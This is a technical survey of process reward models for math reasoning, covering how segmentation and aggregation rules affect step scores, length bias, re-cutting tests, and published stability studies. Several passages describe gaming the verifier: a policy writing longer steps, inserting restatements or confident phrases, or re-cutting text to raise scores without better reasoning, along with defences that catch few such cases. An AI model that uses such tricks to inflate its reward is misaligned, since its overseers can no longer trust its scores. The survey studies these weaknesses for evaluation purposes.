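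An additional step marker can affect only later scores, because this PRM scores each step without using the text that follows it. In the split solution above, the marker could change the closing score of 0.95 but not the opening one. If it lowered the closing score to 0.87, the mean would drop from 0.90 to 0.88, even though the text of the final step had not changed.

The last-score rule has the same problem, because any earlier marker may change the final score. With prefix values, the rule is fully stable only if the boundaries stay out of the PRM's input, for example when a program keeps a list of positions at which to read the scores.

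Prompted language models lack even this partial protection. The critics in *ProcessBench* receive the whole solution divided into paragraphs and return the index of the first paragraph with an error. Even a boundary near the end is in the prompt before the critic judges the first paragraph, so moving it could change the verdict on any paragraph. How much real PRMs react to such changes has to be measured, and Shihab and colleagues test whether scores stay the same under several transformations that preserve correctness.

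### Longer steps and higher scores

Merging two steps produces a longer one, and PRMs appear to favour long steps. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) lengthened the steps of existing solutions, either by repeating a step's text within the step or by having the language model DeepSeek rewrite it more wordily while keeping its meaning and validity. They scored the original and longer versions with the same PRM and recorded each step's score and token count.

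The longer versions consistently scored higher. Zheng and colleagues plot scores against length but give no average difference, so the size of the bias is hard to state. The plot shows the DeepSeek rewrites, which may also make a step clearer. Repetition would be the cleaner comparison because it adds no new wording.

They define the bias of a step as its score minus the score it would have with a different length but the same meaning and correctness. Since they cannot observe that second score directly, they try three corrections:

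- A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every token in the step.
- A bias estimator is a separate network whose output they subtract from the PRM's score. Its training lowers the correlation between the corrected score and length, separately for correct and incorrect steps. A further term keeps the corrected score able to tell the two apart.
- Joint training trains the PRM and the estimator together. It discourages the PRM's score from correlating with length and encourages the estimator's output to do so.

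The test set has sixteen solutions per problem, eight originals and eight lengthened versions. The PRM picks the one with the highest minimum step score. The table gives results for solutions generated by Llama-3-70B-Instruct and scored by a PRM trained on PRM800K, along with the average length of the solutions the PRM picked.

| Correction | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 length | GSM-Plus accuracy | GSM-Plus length |
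|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 555.7 | 71.0% | 324.6 |
| Penalty | 44.8% | 495.1 | 71.5% | 300.1 |
| Estimator | 44.8% | 525.0 | 71.5% | 303.6 |
| Estimator and penalty | 48.0% | 370.4 | 72.1% | 258.6 |
| Estimator and joint training | 48.2% | 494.9 | 73.2% | 237.4 |
| All three | 49.2% | 313.2 | 73.8% | 202.5 |

The accuracy gain is more informative than the fall in length. A lengthened version has the same reasoning as its original, so choosing the shorter one cannot turn a wrong answer into a correct one. The corrected PRM must have picked different reasoning on some problems, which suggests that length had led the PRM to rank worse solutions above better ones. Joint training may also have improved the PRM in other ways. The selections are shorter partly because the method subtracts points for length, whereas a PRM indifferent to length would pick the long version about as often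 as the short one.

Results for the other two writing models were weaker. With all three corrections, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 37.0% to 37.2% for MetaMath-Mistral-7B and from 30.4% to 31.4% for MuggleMath-13B. *CoLD* says that a penalty alone can reduce accuracy, but in its own table accuracy stays level on MATH500 and rises slightly on GSM-Plus.

If PRMs favor longer steps, a merged step will score higher than the product of the original steps' scores. For two steps scored 0.95 and 0.80, the product is 0.76, but the PRM might give the merged step 0.85. Merging would then raise the minimum score from 0.80 to 0.85 instead of lowering it to 0.76. A policy could therefore score higher by writing longer steps, without reasoning better.

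*CoLD* adds text to steps without moving their boundaries, so it does not establish this. Lengthening the steps also lengthens the whole solution, and the PRM may be responding to the total amount of text before the scoring position, which merging doesn't change. A merged step also makes the claims of both its parts, so it has more ways to be wrong than a lengthened step, which makes the same claims in more words. A PRM could therefore give higher scores to wordy steps and still give lower scores to merged ones. The experiment is a good reason to test merging for a length effect, but it can't be used to estimate the result.

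The length penalty can also make scores depend on where the steps are cut. Suppose two steps of 50 tokens each score 0.90, and the penalty is 0.001 per token. Each step then has a corrected score of 0.85. If the steps are merged and the PRM also gives the combined step 0.90, the penalty for its 100 tokens is 0.10 and the corrected score is 0.80. The minimum and the mean of the corrected scores both fall, even though the PRM's raw score is unchanged.

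### Training on coarse and fine steps together

Training a PRM on several cuts of the same reasoning can make it less dependent on any one of them. CFPRM, the coarse-to-fine method of Hu and colleagues, does something close to this. It merges steps in windows of size C, starting with the largest C, then reduces C by one and merges the original steps again, repeating until C reaches 1. The PRM trains on the coarsest examples first. It scores new solutions by single steps.

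The experiments use PRM800K and three training losses: binary cross-entropy, squared error, and a loss that ranks steps against one another. Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one general and one specialized in mathematics, each serve as the base for a PRM and generate up to 64 candidate solutions per problem. With a maximum window size of two, average accuracy changed as follows.

| Loss | General model, GSM-Plus | General model, MATH500 | Math model, GSM-Plus | Math model, MATH500 |
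|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.6 → 68.7 | 75.4 → 76.4 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 82.0 → 82.6 |
| Squared error | 68.4 → 69.7 | 71.7 → 75.1 | 69.1 → 70.4 | 81.8 → 82.6 |
| Ranking | 67.5 → 69.1 | 75.3 → 76.4 | 71.3 → 71.8 | 84.1 → 85.0 |

Each figure averages four settings, in which the PRM chose among 8, 16, 32 or 64 candidates. All twelve averages rose. Of the 48 individual results, 43 rose and three fell. Hu and colleagues also tried windows of two, three and four with the math model, and two or three generally worked best. With a window of four, the ranking loss gave no gain on GSM-Plus, and on MATH500 it did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that large windows hide the dependence of one step on the next, which the ranking loss relies on.

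Merging also adds training examples, so some of the gain could come from more training. The paper has no comparison run with the same number of extra examples left unmerged. The PRM scores only single steps in the tests, so the results do not show whether it would now score the same solution more consistently when it is cut into different steps.

CFPRM gives a merged step the label of its last member. Under a more familiar rule, which *ProcessBench* uses, a step is wrong if it contains an error of any kind. The two rules disagree when the error comes before the last member of the merged step. In the earlier seven-step example, the merged steps 4 to 6 count as correct under CFPRM's rule but would count as wrong under the other.

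The any-error rule fits correctness scores, while CFPRM's rule fits prefix values because the end of step 6 is the same position whether or not a boundary precedes step 5. Hu and colleagues justify CFPRM's rule by citing Math-Shepherd, whose labels come from rollouts.

If a PRM reads markers in its input, the merged example has the same text and end label as the original but lacks the markers inside the window. Training on both versions should teach the PRM to return the same score at a position regardless of the boundaries before it. If boundaries only select where to read the scores, the merged example repeats some of the original labels and teaches the PRM nothing new about the cut.

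The experiments probably provide little evidence about which labelling rule is better. The any-error rule would be the natural choice for PRM800K, which has human correctness labels. But *ProcessBench* notes that solutions in the second phase of PRM800K's test set stop at the first error. If the training solutions stop there too, an error can only be the last step in its window, and both rules assign the same label.

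## Testing a verifier by re-cutting the same text

A metamorphic test checks whether a program's outputs on two related inputs are related as they should be. A sorting program, for example, should return the same list after someone shuffles its input. Software engineers use such tests when they can't easily say what the correct output is, which they call the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) describes running the program on a source case, deriving a follow-up case from it, running that too, and treating any violation of the expected relation as a fault. The method suits PRMs because two cuts of the same text should get the same score, even though nobody can say whether a solution deserves 0.83 or 0.79.

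A weaker relation, sufficient for best-of-N selection, requires only that solutions to the same problem keep the same ranking after re-cutting. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) propose a similar criterion, style invariance, under which edits that preserve meaning should leave the score unchanged. Re-cutting is a cleaner test because it changes none of the words.

A violation can come from the PRM, the aggregation rule or both. For example, the mean of perfectly accurate correctness scores rises as the text is cut into finer steps, so a PRM that makes no mistakes still fails the test when its scores are averaged. A verifier that gives every step 0.5 passes under the minimum, the mean and the last score, even though it can't distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. The test therefore needs several aggregation rules and some measure of accuracy.

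### Preparing and scoring the versions

The tester first stores each solution as one string without boundary markers, and each way of cutting it as a list of positions in that string, so every version has the same wording. A program can check this by removing the markers from each version and comparing the results character by character.

This matters most when a language model places the boundaries. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), which builds PRM training data for long solutions with self-correction, replaces all line breaks with spaces and has language models divide the text again, much as *ProcessBench* does. A model that copies out a long solution may correct a typo or drop a sentence, so the tester should take only the boundary positions from its output and apply them to the stored string.

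Five cuts cover a wide range of step sizes.

| Cut | Where the boundaries go | Point to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | After every sentence | The point in "2.5" does not end a sentence |
| Paragraph | At the blank lines of the original | Some solutions have none |
| Merged pairs | After every second sentence | An odd sentence may remain at the end |
| Fixed token count | After every 50 tokens, for example | Boundaries can fall inside a calculation |
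| Whole solution | Only at the end | All five aggregation rules must agree |

Wang and colleagues merge only two steps at a time in their training data because larger groups mix too many kinds of label. A re-cutting test doesn't label steps, so it can also merge three or four at a time.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts by token count but moves each boundary to the next line break, which gives cleaner segments. A tester could run the test with and without this adjustment to check the claim in the survey by Zheng and colleagues that PRMs penalize valid steps after an awkward cut. Steps would often end in the middle of a calculation without the adjustment, but not with it. The adjustment can also reduce the number of steps, so the tester should compare versions with the same number of steps.

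Treating the whole solution as one step turns the PRM into an outcome reward model. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a function that both divides a solution into steps and scores them, so an outcome reward model is a PRM with one step. A whole solution is an extreme input for a PRM trained on short steps, so a strange score on it is weak evidence of how the PRM scores moderate cuts.

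The PRM then scores each version from the beginning, in the format used in its training, and the tester saves the full list of step scores. All five aggregation rules use these same lists, so any difference between their results comes from the formulas. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) notes that an ordinary PRM returns identical scores when it runs again on the same input. A generative PRM that samples its critiques gives scores that vary between runs, so the tester has to run it several times on an unchanged version to measure that variation.

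### What to measure

Score drift is a solution's score under a new cut minus its score under a reference cut, such as the paragraph cut. Plotting drift against the change in the number of steps shows whether finer cuts systematically raise or lower scores. Average drift can be near zero even when individual scores change a lot in both directions, so the average absolute drift is needed too. Drift in the last score is especially informative because only the markers in the PRM's input can cause it.

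For ranking, the basic measure is the share of problems whose top-ranked solution changes after re-cutting. Many of these changes will be harmless because the old and new solutions give the same answer, so the tester should also count how often a correct solution replaces a wrong one and how often a wrong solution replaces a correct one.

The third measure is how much the correlation between solution scores and correctness (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) drops after re-cutting. A correlation pooled across problems partly measures whether the verifier scores solutions to easy problems higher than solutions to hard ones, which doesn't help it choose among solutions to the same problem. Computing the correlation within each problem and then averaging avoids this.

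All these comparisons are paired, since both cuts apply to the same solutions and problems. Suppose a new cut yields ten more correct choices on 500 problems. If it gains 12 problems and loses 2, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If it gains 60 and loses 50, it would occur by chance about 39% of the time. The tester can't distinguish these cases from the two accuracies alone. To estimate uncertainty in drift and correlation, the tester should resample whole problems, because several solutions to one problem are not independent.

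### Controls

Changing the number of steps also changes where they end. To separate the two effects, the tester can keep the number of steps fixed and randomly choose another set of sentence ends as boundaries. If scores differ as much between these versions as between coarse and fine cuts, then boundary position matters and a correction based on step count won't help.

A useful variant is to split the text as *PRPO* does, at the k highest peaks in uncertainty that lie at least m tokens apart. Long outputs then all get the same number of segments, and the tester can compare these k points with k random ones.

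The other important control is the choice of which candidates to re-cut. In an invented example, solution A has three steps, each scored 0.95, and solution B has four steps, each scored 0.96. The table gives the product of each solution's step scores when every new part keeps the score of the step it came from.

| Change | Steps in A | Steps in B | Product of A | Product of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
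| None | 3 | 4 | 0.857 | 0.849 | A |
| Halve the steps of A only | 6 | 4 | 0.735 | 0.849 | B |
| Halve the steps of both | 6 | 8 | 0.735 | 0.721 | A |
| Apply a new rule unevenly | 9 | 5 | 0.630 | 0.815 | B |

*Step-GRPO* (2026), a method that trains models to reason more briefly, splits text at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". It argues that an imperfect word list does little harm because it biases step counts equally for all completions of a problem, which leaves their relative ranking unchanged. This argument concerns the method's own efficiency reward, but if correct, it would also apply to PRM scores. The third row of the table supports it, but the last row contradicts it. The same rule can triple the number of steps in completion A and barely increase the number in completion B, because A contains more of the trigger words.

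Both versions of the test are worth running. Re-cutting one candidate measures how much formatting can raise a solution's score, and re-cutting every candidate measures the effect of changing the splitting rule.

### Published comparisons of splitting methods

No published study appears to re-cut identical text and report how a PRM's scores change. The closest result is an ablation in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, in which the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose among solutions by their minimum step score. The ablation compared splitting the solutions by simple rules with having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert a marker between steps.

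With eight candidates, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.1% for the smaller PRM and from 48.2% to 49.9% for the larger one. With two candidates, both gained only 0.3 points. Replacing the minimum with a form of mean, while keeping the simple splitting rules, lowered accuracy with eight candidates by 4.1 and 4.4 points, so the aggregation rule mattered more than the splitter.

The splitter is a language model that writes out each solution again, so it may have altered the wording. If it didn't, the cut alone changed which solutions the PRMs chose. The ablation gives accuracies but not score drift or counts of gained and lost problems. The accuracies are unweighted averages over seven benchmarks and three writing models. One of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct AIME answer for one writing model raises the average by 0.16 points, and eight more would account for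 the smaller PRM's whole gain.

*SmartSwitch* (2025) compares four ways of splitting reasoning into steps and finds larger differences. Its system looks for signs that a reasoning model is abandoning a line of thought, scores that thought with a PRM, and sends the model back to it if the score is above 0.7. Accuracy on AIME 2025 for two of the five models was as follows.

| Splitting method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation |
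|---|---|---|
| A language model divides the text | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Paragraphs in groups of fixed size | 26.7% | 53.3% |
| Single paragraphs | 26.7% | 53.3% |
| Transition words, then paragraphs if over 200 tokens | 36.7% | 66.7% |

The PRM's scores determine whether the system intervenes, so once two segmentations lead to different decisions, the reasoning that follows differs too. These results therefore compare whole systems rather than isolating the effect of re-cutting the same text. The gaps of ten and 13.4 points are also only three and four problems out of 30.

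### Inserting restatements: EST-PRM

The nearest published test of score stability comes from *EST-PRM*, a 2026 preprint by Shihab and colleagues. They inserted steps that restate earlier ones, using templates such as "Let me restate what we have so far", and compared each PRM's scores before and after. The final answer stays the same, so they argue that its correctness cannot justify any change in the score.

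Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated 5,000 solutions, five for each of 1,000 problems from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench. As instructed, it planted an error near the middle of half of the solutions while preserving the style. Removing unusable outputs and invalid transformations left 4,687 solutions. Three annotators checked 500 transformed solutions without knowing the PRM scores, and judged that the restatements preserved the final answer in 99.2% of cases and valid reasoning in 96.4%.

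Another transformation reordered steps that don't depend on each other, and one more added confident phrases such as "Clearly". The table shows the correlation between score and correctness before any change, how far that correlation fell after each structural transformation, and how many scores rose by more than 10% after the restatements.

| Verifier | Initial correlation | Fall after restatements | Fall after reordering | Scores up more than 10% after restatements |
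|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | Not given |

RLHFlow's correlation rose slightly after both changes, but it started so low that it had little room to fall. The confident phrases had small effects, at most 0.020 for any model. Reordering keeps the number of steps fixed, as the equal-count control does, but it also changes the order of the text. For Math-Shepherd and Skywork, reordering lowered the correlation more than adding steps did, which suggests that correcting for step count would leave much of their instability in place.

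Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.027 after the restatements, even though more than a fifth of its scores rose by over 10%. This uneven movement, which the average hides, weakens the correlation. Neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012. Shihab and colleagues call this drop insignificant, although the reported margin of ±0.005 excludes zero. The result suggests that what an added step says matters more than its presence. Confirming this would require filler that adds as many steps as the restatements do, and *EST-PRM* doesn't give the number of added steps.

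### The role of the mean

The theorem on inserted steps in *EST-PRM* assumes that a solution's score is the mean of its step scores, and Shihab and colleagues calculated scores this way for all five PRMs. They attribute Math-Shepherd's lower average to restatements that scored slightly below the original steps. The paper's example adds two restatements to a three-step solution. If that ratio were typical, the restatements would have scored about 0.07 below the original average.

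This calculation assumes that the original steps keep their scores, but the restatements may also change the scores of later steps. Without the individual step scores, we can't tell how much of the 0.027 drop comes from the new steps and how much comes from changes to the old ones.

The mean is also not the usual way to combine step scores for some PRMs in the table. Tiwari and colleagues use the last score for Skywork, which they describe as estimating the chance of success, and the minimum for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained to locate the first error. With the minimum, a Qwen score could rise only if the PRM scored the original steps higher, so the 47.6% may largely reflect the choice of the mean.

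Dilution would explain much of that figure. Qwen's scores are probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so a score above 0.91 can't rise by more than 10%. The scores that rose that much must have started lower, and many of them probably belong to solutions with a planted error. Adding a few harmless restatements with high scores would reduce the effect of one bad step on the mean. This effect should be greater in short solutions, where each added step carries more weight. The restatements did more damage on GSM8K, whose solutions are shorter on average.

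The critic is a language model prompted to output 1 if every step of the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. It has no step scores to average, and its correlation hardly changed. This fits the idea that averaging causes part of the instability, but the critic also differs from the PRMs in its training and output format. Shihab and colleagues treat the critic as a control and do not recommend critics over PRMs on this evidence.

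### Why insertion is a different test

Inserting a restatement changes the text, so a PRM might reasonably give a clear summary a high score or a pointless one a low score. The deletion test in *StrictPRMBench* also changes the text. Re-cutting leaves the text unchanged, so it needs no annotators to confirm that the reasoning is preserved. Insertion also only adds steps and never merges them. A PRM's scores could change a lot with restatements and not at all with line breaks, or the reverse, so none of the figures in *EST-PRM* estimates the effect of re-segmentation.

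### Penalizing the number of steps

Shihab and colleagues tried three defences on Math-Shepherd. One subtracts a penalty for length, measured in steps, from the PRM's score:

penalized score = PRM score − 0.02 × number of steps.

The first defence flags a solution if its penalized score rises by more than 10% after the transformation. The second takes the lower of the PRM's and the critic's scores and applies a similar threshold. The third, conformal abstention, sets a cutoff from scores on 1,000 untouched solutions and rejects any solution whose score falls outside the expected range.

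| Defence | Restated solutions flagged | Untouched solutions flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | 13% | 4% | 0.63 |
| Lower of PRM and critic | 19% | 5% | 0.72 |
| Conformal abstention | 0% | 1% | 0.53 |

AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random altered solution above a random untouched one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Conformal abstention fails because the altered solutions' scores still look ordinary. The other two detectors catch fewer than one in five restated solutions, and they need the original's score, which is unavailable when the verifier is given only the padded version.

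The low figure for the length penalty is also ambiguous. With the penalty, only 13% of Math-Shepherd's scores rose by more than 10%, compared with 22.4% without it. The penalty removes some of the gain from padding when used for scoring, but it misses most restated solutions when used to detect them.

Like the per-token penalty in *CoLD*, this penalty makes the score depend on how the text is cut, but here finer cuts lower the score. Suppose a ten-step solution has a mean score of 0.90. If every step is split in half and each half keeps the original step's score, the mean stays at 0.90, but the penalized score falls from 0.70 to 0.50. If the whole text counts as one step and still scores 0.90, the penalized score is 0.88.

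## Effects on choosing among sampled solutions

Best-of-N selection uses only the top of the ranking, so a solution's score can change a lot without changing the choice. Suppose the leading candidate has a product of 0.90 and the runner-up has 0.80. Under the copying rule, splitting one of the leader's steps in two multiplies its product by that step's score. The runner-up is then chosen only if that score is below 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.889. In a larger pool, the runner-up is usually closer to the leader, so a smaller change can reverse their order.

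If all N solutions have k steps, the geometric mean is the kth root of the product. Taking a root preserves the order, so both rules choose the same solution. But sampled solutions normally have different numbers of steps, and then the two rules can disagree, as in this invented example.

| Candidate | Steps | Score of every step | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution, cut finely | 40 | 0.99 | 0.669 | 0.99 |
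| Same text, cut coarsely | 10 | 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| Weaker solution | 5 | 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.95 |

The product rule ranks the sound solution above the weaker one when the sound solution is cut into 10 steps, but below it when the sound solution is cut into 40. The order reverses between 25 and 26 steps, as the sound solution's score falls from 0.778 to 0.770. The other four rules give the sound solution 0.99 under either cut and rank it above the weaker one.

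The example assumes that the PRM is as likely to give 0.99 to a long step as to a short one. If the scores were consistent probabilities, each of the ten longer steps would score 0.961, the product would stay at 0.669, and the weaker solution would win under both cuts. That might be the right choice, because if each of the forty steps really had a 1% chance of being wrong, the solution would have about a one-in-three chance of containing an error. But if a PRM gives 0.99 to every step that looks fine, whatever its length, its scores don't measure the chance of error, and their product mostly penalizes the number of steps.

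### Deleting one step from one candidate

Zheng measured how often a change to one candidate's steps changes the choice. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote 32 solutions to each problem from GSM8K and MATH-500. Seven models scored them: five PRMs and two InternLM2 reward models that were not trained as step scorers and had to be adapted to score partial solutions. The test has five stages:

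1. A default rule picks a source solution from the pool. The rule is the minimum for the five PRMs and the last score for the InternLM2 models.
2. One step disappears from a copy of that solution. Its absence should leave a gap in the written derivation, but the final answer stays the same.
3. The model scores the shortened copy.
4. The copy replaces the last solution in the pool, or the second-to-last if the last one is the default rule's own choice.
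5. Each aggregation rule chooses again from the altered pool.

The table shows how often the choice changed under the product and under the geometric mean.

| Scoring model | GSM8K, product | GSM8K, geometric mean | MATH-500, product | MATH-500, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B | 32.6% | 5.8% | 31.2% | 13.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 15.6% | 6.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 10.2% | 3.9% | 19.4% | 11.1% |
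| Skywork-7B | 24.1% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| Skywork-1.5B | 22.0% | 11.6% | 21.0% | 8.9% |
| RLHFlow-8B | 4.4% | 2.8% | 12.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 4.0% | 3.2% | 8.2% | 6.9% |

The product's choice changed more often in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 9.65 percentage points (95% interval 8.46 to 10.86). After a correction for making 14 comparisons, 11 of the differences are statistically significant. The interval reflects only uncertainty about the problems. The scoring models, solutions and deletions are held fixed, so it can't be used to predict the result for another PRM or another writing model.

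Part of the effect is mechanical, because deleting a step removes a factor below 1 from the product. In Zheng's illustration, deleting the 0.7 from scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 raises the product by 43% but the geometric mean by only 5%. The solution selected by geometric mean still changed in 3% to 13% of cases, so adjusting for the number of steps doesn't make selection stable.

Replacing a solution can also change the choice by removing the previous first choice. Zheng therefore repeated the analysis without the cases in which the replaced solution was either rule's first choice. The difference was 9.86 points in the remaining 4,459 of 4,622 cases. Whenever a rule's choice changed in these cases, the new choice was the copy with the missing step.

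The differences between the product and the geometric mean are small for the Qwen PRM. In the restricted sample, the chosen solution changed on 12 of 397 GSM8K problems under the product and on 7 under the geometric mean. It changed only under the product on five problems and only under the geometric mean on none, which gives an exact p-value of 0.0625. This is the lowest two-sided value possible with five problems, so the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. On MATH-500, the chosen solution changed on 17 of 302 problems under the product and on 11 under the geometric mean. It changed only under the product on seven problems and only under the geometric mean on one, which gives p = 0.0703. Intervals from resampling the problems exclude zero on both benchmarks, but these are unreliable with so few informative cases. The results are compatible with a small effect for this PRM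 but do not establish one.

Across all models, the product also changed its choice more often than the minimum, by 10.1 points, and more often than the last score, by 12.7 points. The test's design should have made the minimum's choice easier to change, so it does not explain why the minimum changed less often. For the five PRMs, the source solution was the minimum's first choice, so the shortened copy only needed a higher lowest score than the source to win. Under the product, the copy had to beat the product's first choice, which scores at least as high as the source.

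A second experiment compared deleting necessary steps with deleting redundant ones, using 200 matched pairs per benchmark. The product rose less often when the deleted step was necessary, with a difference of 9 to 41 percentage points depending on the model and benchmark. This suggests that the models lower their scores for some solutions that are missing a necessary step, though often not enough to cancel the gain from having one factor fewer. The two deletions in a pair almost always come from different problems, so differences between the problems could explain part of this result.

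### Different choices, similar accuracy

Zheng also compared the two rules on the pools before any deletion, using the Qwen PRM and 500 problems from each benchmark. The "neither correct" row follows from the others by subtraction.

| Result | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, product | 447 | 372 |
| Correct choices, geometric mean | 447 | 369 |
| Problems on which the rules chose different solutions | 121 | 216 |
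| Of these, both choices correct | 107 | 149 |
| Of these, only the product's choice correct | 3 | 8 |
| Of these, only the geometric mean's choice correct | 3 | 5 |
| Of these, neither correct | 8 | 54 |

The two rules chose different solutions for 337 problems, but the choice affected whether the answer was right for only 19 of them. On MATH-500, the product is 0.6 points more accurate than the geometric mean, with an interval from 0.8 points less accurate to 2.0 points more accurate.

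Two correct solutions can differ in the quality of their reasoning, which answer accuracy doesn't measure. In ordinary pools, most human reviewers had no preference between the product's choice and another rule's choice for 374 of 420 pairs. Reviewers also compared 200 pairs on which the rules disagreed after a deletion. The majority preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 pairs, had no preference in 84 and preferred the product's choice in one. The other two pairs had no majority. These 200 pairs were selected because the rules disagreed, and the solutions differed in length, so the result can't show how often the product picks worse reasoning in normal use.

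### Missing records and withdrawn claims

The current version of *StrictPRMBench* withdraws or narrows several earlier claims:

- An earlier version reported agreement among three independent experts. Their completed files turned out to be identical down to the byte, so they support at most one expert's judgment.
- Results for pools of eight, repeated with 20 random seeds, lack the underlying records. This is an important gap, because Qwen's published evaluation of this PRM uses the product with eight candidates.
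- A claim about a 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM rested on 600 problems from two benchmarks. Records exist for only 143 GSM8K problems, on which the product changed its choice 13 times and the geometric mean 8 times (p = 0.125).
- An older summary reported no cases in which a deletion turned a correct choice into a wrong one. The surviving records do not contain enough information to check this.

The main test's records include the solution each rule chose but not the step scores of the shortened copies. Other researchers can therefore recount the changed choices, but they can't try a new aggregation rule on the same test or work out how much of each change came from the formula and how much from rescoring.

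The test also gives little direct evidence about re-segmentation, because deleting a step removes part of the reasoning and merging steps does not. Suppose two steps score 0.95 and 0.80, so together they contribute a factor of 0.76 to the product. If the other scores stay the same, deleting the second step raises that factor to 0.95. Merging the two steps raises it only to 0.80 if the merged step scores 0.80, and leaves it unchanged if the merged step scores 0.76.

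The scale also differs, because Zheng altered one step in one of 32 candidates, whereas a new splitting rule can add or remove many boundaries in all of them. Selection could therefore be more stable when steps are merged than when they are deleted, or less stable when the splitter changes completely, and the 9.65-point figure is not an estimate of either effect.

### Aggregation rules on ordinary samples

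Other studies compare aggregation rules without editing the solutions. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Qwen PRMs, used each PRM to choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They recommend using the last step's score only for PRMs trained on rollouts. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, with the best rule for each PRM in bold.

| PRM | Training labels | Last score | Product | Minimum |
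|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 64.1% | 64.2% | **64.5%** |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 63.9% | **64.2%** | 63.4% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.1% | **64.9%** | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | **65.4%** | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7% | 64.9% | **65.6%** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts, filtered by a judge | 66.1% | **67.6%** | 67.1% |
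| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts, filtered by a judge | 68.5% | **69.3%** | 69.2% |

The averages only partly support this recommendation. The last score is the best rule for just one of the four PRMs trained on unfiltered rollouts. Zhang and colleagues trained two PRMs from the same base model, which allow the cleanest comparison. Using the last score instead of the minimum raises the average by 0.5 points for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data and lowers it by 0.9 points for the one trained on PRM800K, as expected from their argument about prefix-value scores.

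Much of the disagreement comes from one benchmark, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On this benchmark, the last score did worse than the product for all seven PRMs in the table, by up to 5.5 points. Without it, the last score has the highest average for three of the four rollout-trained PRMs (the exception is RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B), and the minimum is still best for the PRM trained on human labels.

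The model that writes the solutions also matters. When Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote them, the last score ranked first for only one PRM in the table, the largest, where it tied with the product at 70.7%. For the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data, the three averages were within 0.2 points of one another, so the last score no longer had an advantage.

Two other pairs of PRMs show how large the effect of the rule can be. The two EurusPRM models learn step scores from labels on whole responses. On solutions generated by the 7-billion-parameter model, using their minimum step score beat using the last by 3.7 and 4.1 points. For the two Skywork PRMs, the last score was best, by 0.5 and 0.8 points over the next rule. The source of the training labels therefore helps in choosing a rule but does not determine which one is best.

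The choice of rule can also change which PRM appears better. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data beats the one trained on PRM800K under the last score (65.4% to 64.7%), but loses under the product (64.3% to 64.9%) and the minimum (64.9% to 65.6%). This complicates comparisons between papers that use different rules. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used the minimum for every PRM in its best-of-8 comparison, including those trained on rollouts, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the product throughout their main comparison.

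*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) used the minimum step score for best-of-N and the product of the step scores for weighted voting, in which each solution votes for its answer with a weight equal to its score. Weighted voting depends on the sizes of the scores, so cutting solutions into finer steps can change the chosen answer even if the solutions' ranking stays the same.

For example, suppose three sound solutions with 40 steps each support one answer, and two weaker solutions with five steps each support another. With the scores from the first table, each sound solution ranks below each weaker one, but the totals are 2.01 and 1.55, so the sound solutions' answer wins. If every step of the sound solutions is cut in two and both halves keep the score of 0.99, each product falls to 0.448. Their total falls to 1.34, and the other answer wins.

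### A comparison with short solutions

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, compared four aggregation rules for a PRM that reads each solution twice, once with the steps in their normal order and once in reverse. A small network combines the two scores for each step. The experiments covered 54 combinations of two benchmarks, three models for generating solutions, three base models for the PRM and three training losses. Each result is the average accuracy across pools of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 solutions.

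| Aggregation rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean | 47.45% |
| Minimum | 47.34% |
| Product | 47.01% |
| Maximum | 45.88% |

The first three rules are within half a point of one another. The solutions appear to have only about three or four steps on average, so the product can't penalize extra steps much. The rules could differ more on solutions with forty steps. Zhang, Gao and colleagues chose the minimum as their default, although the mean scored slightly higher, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof.

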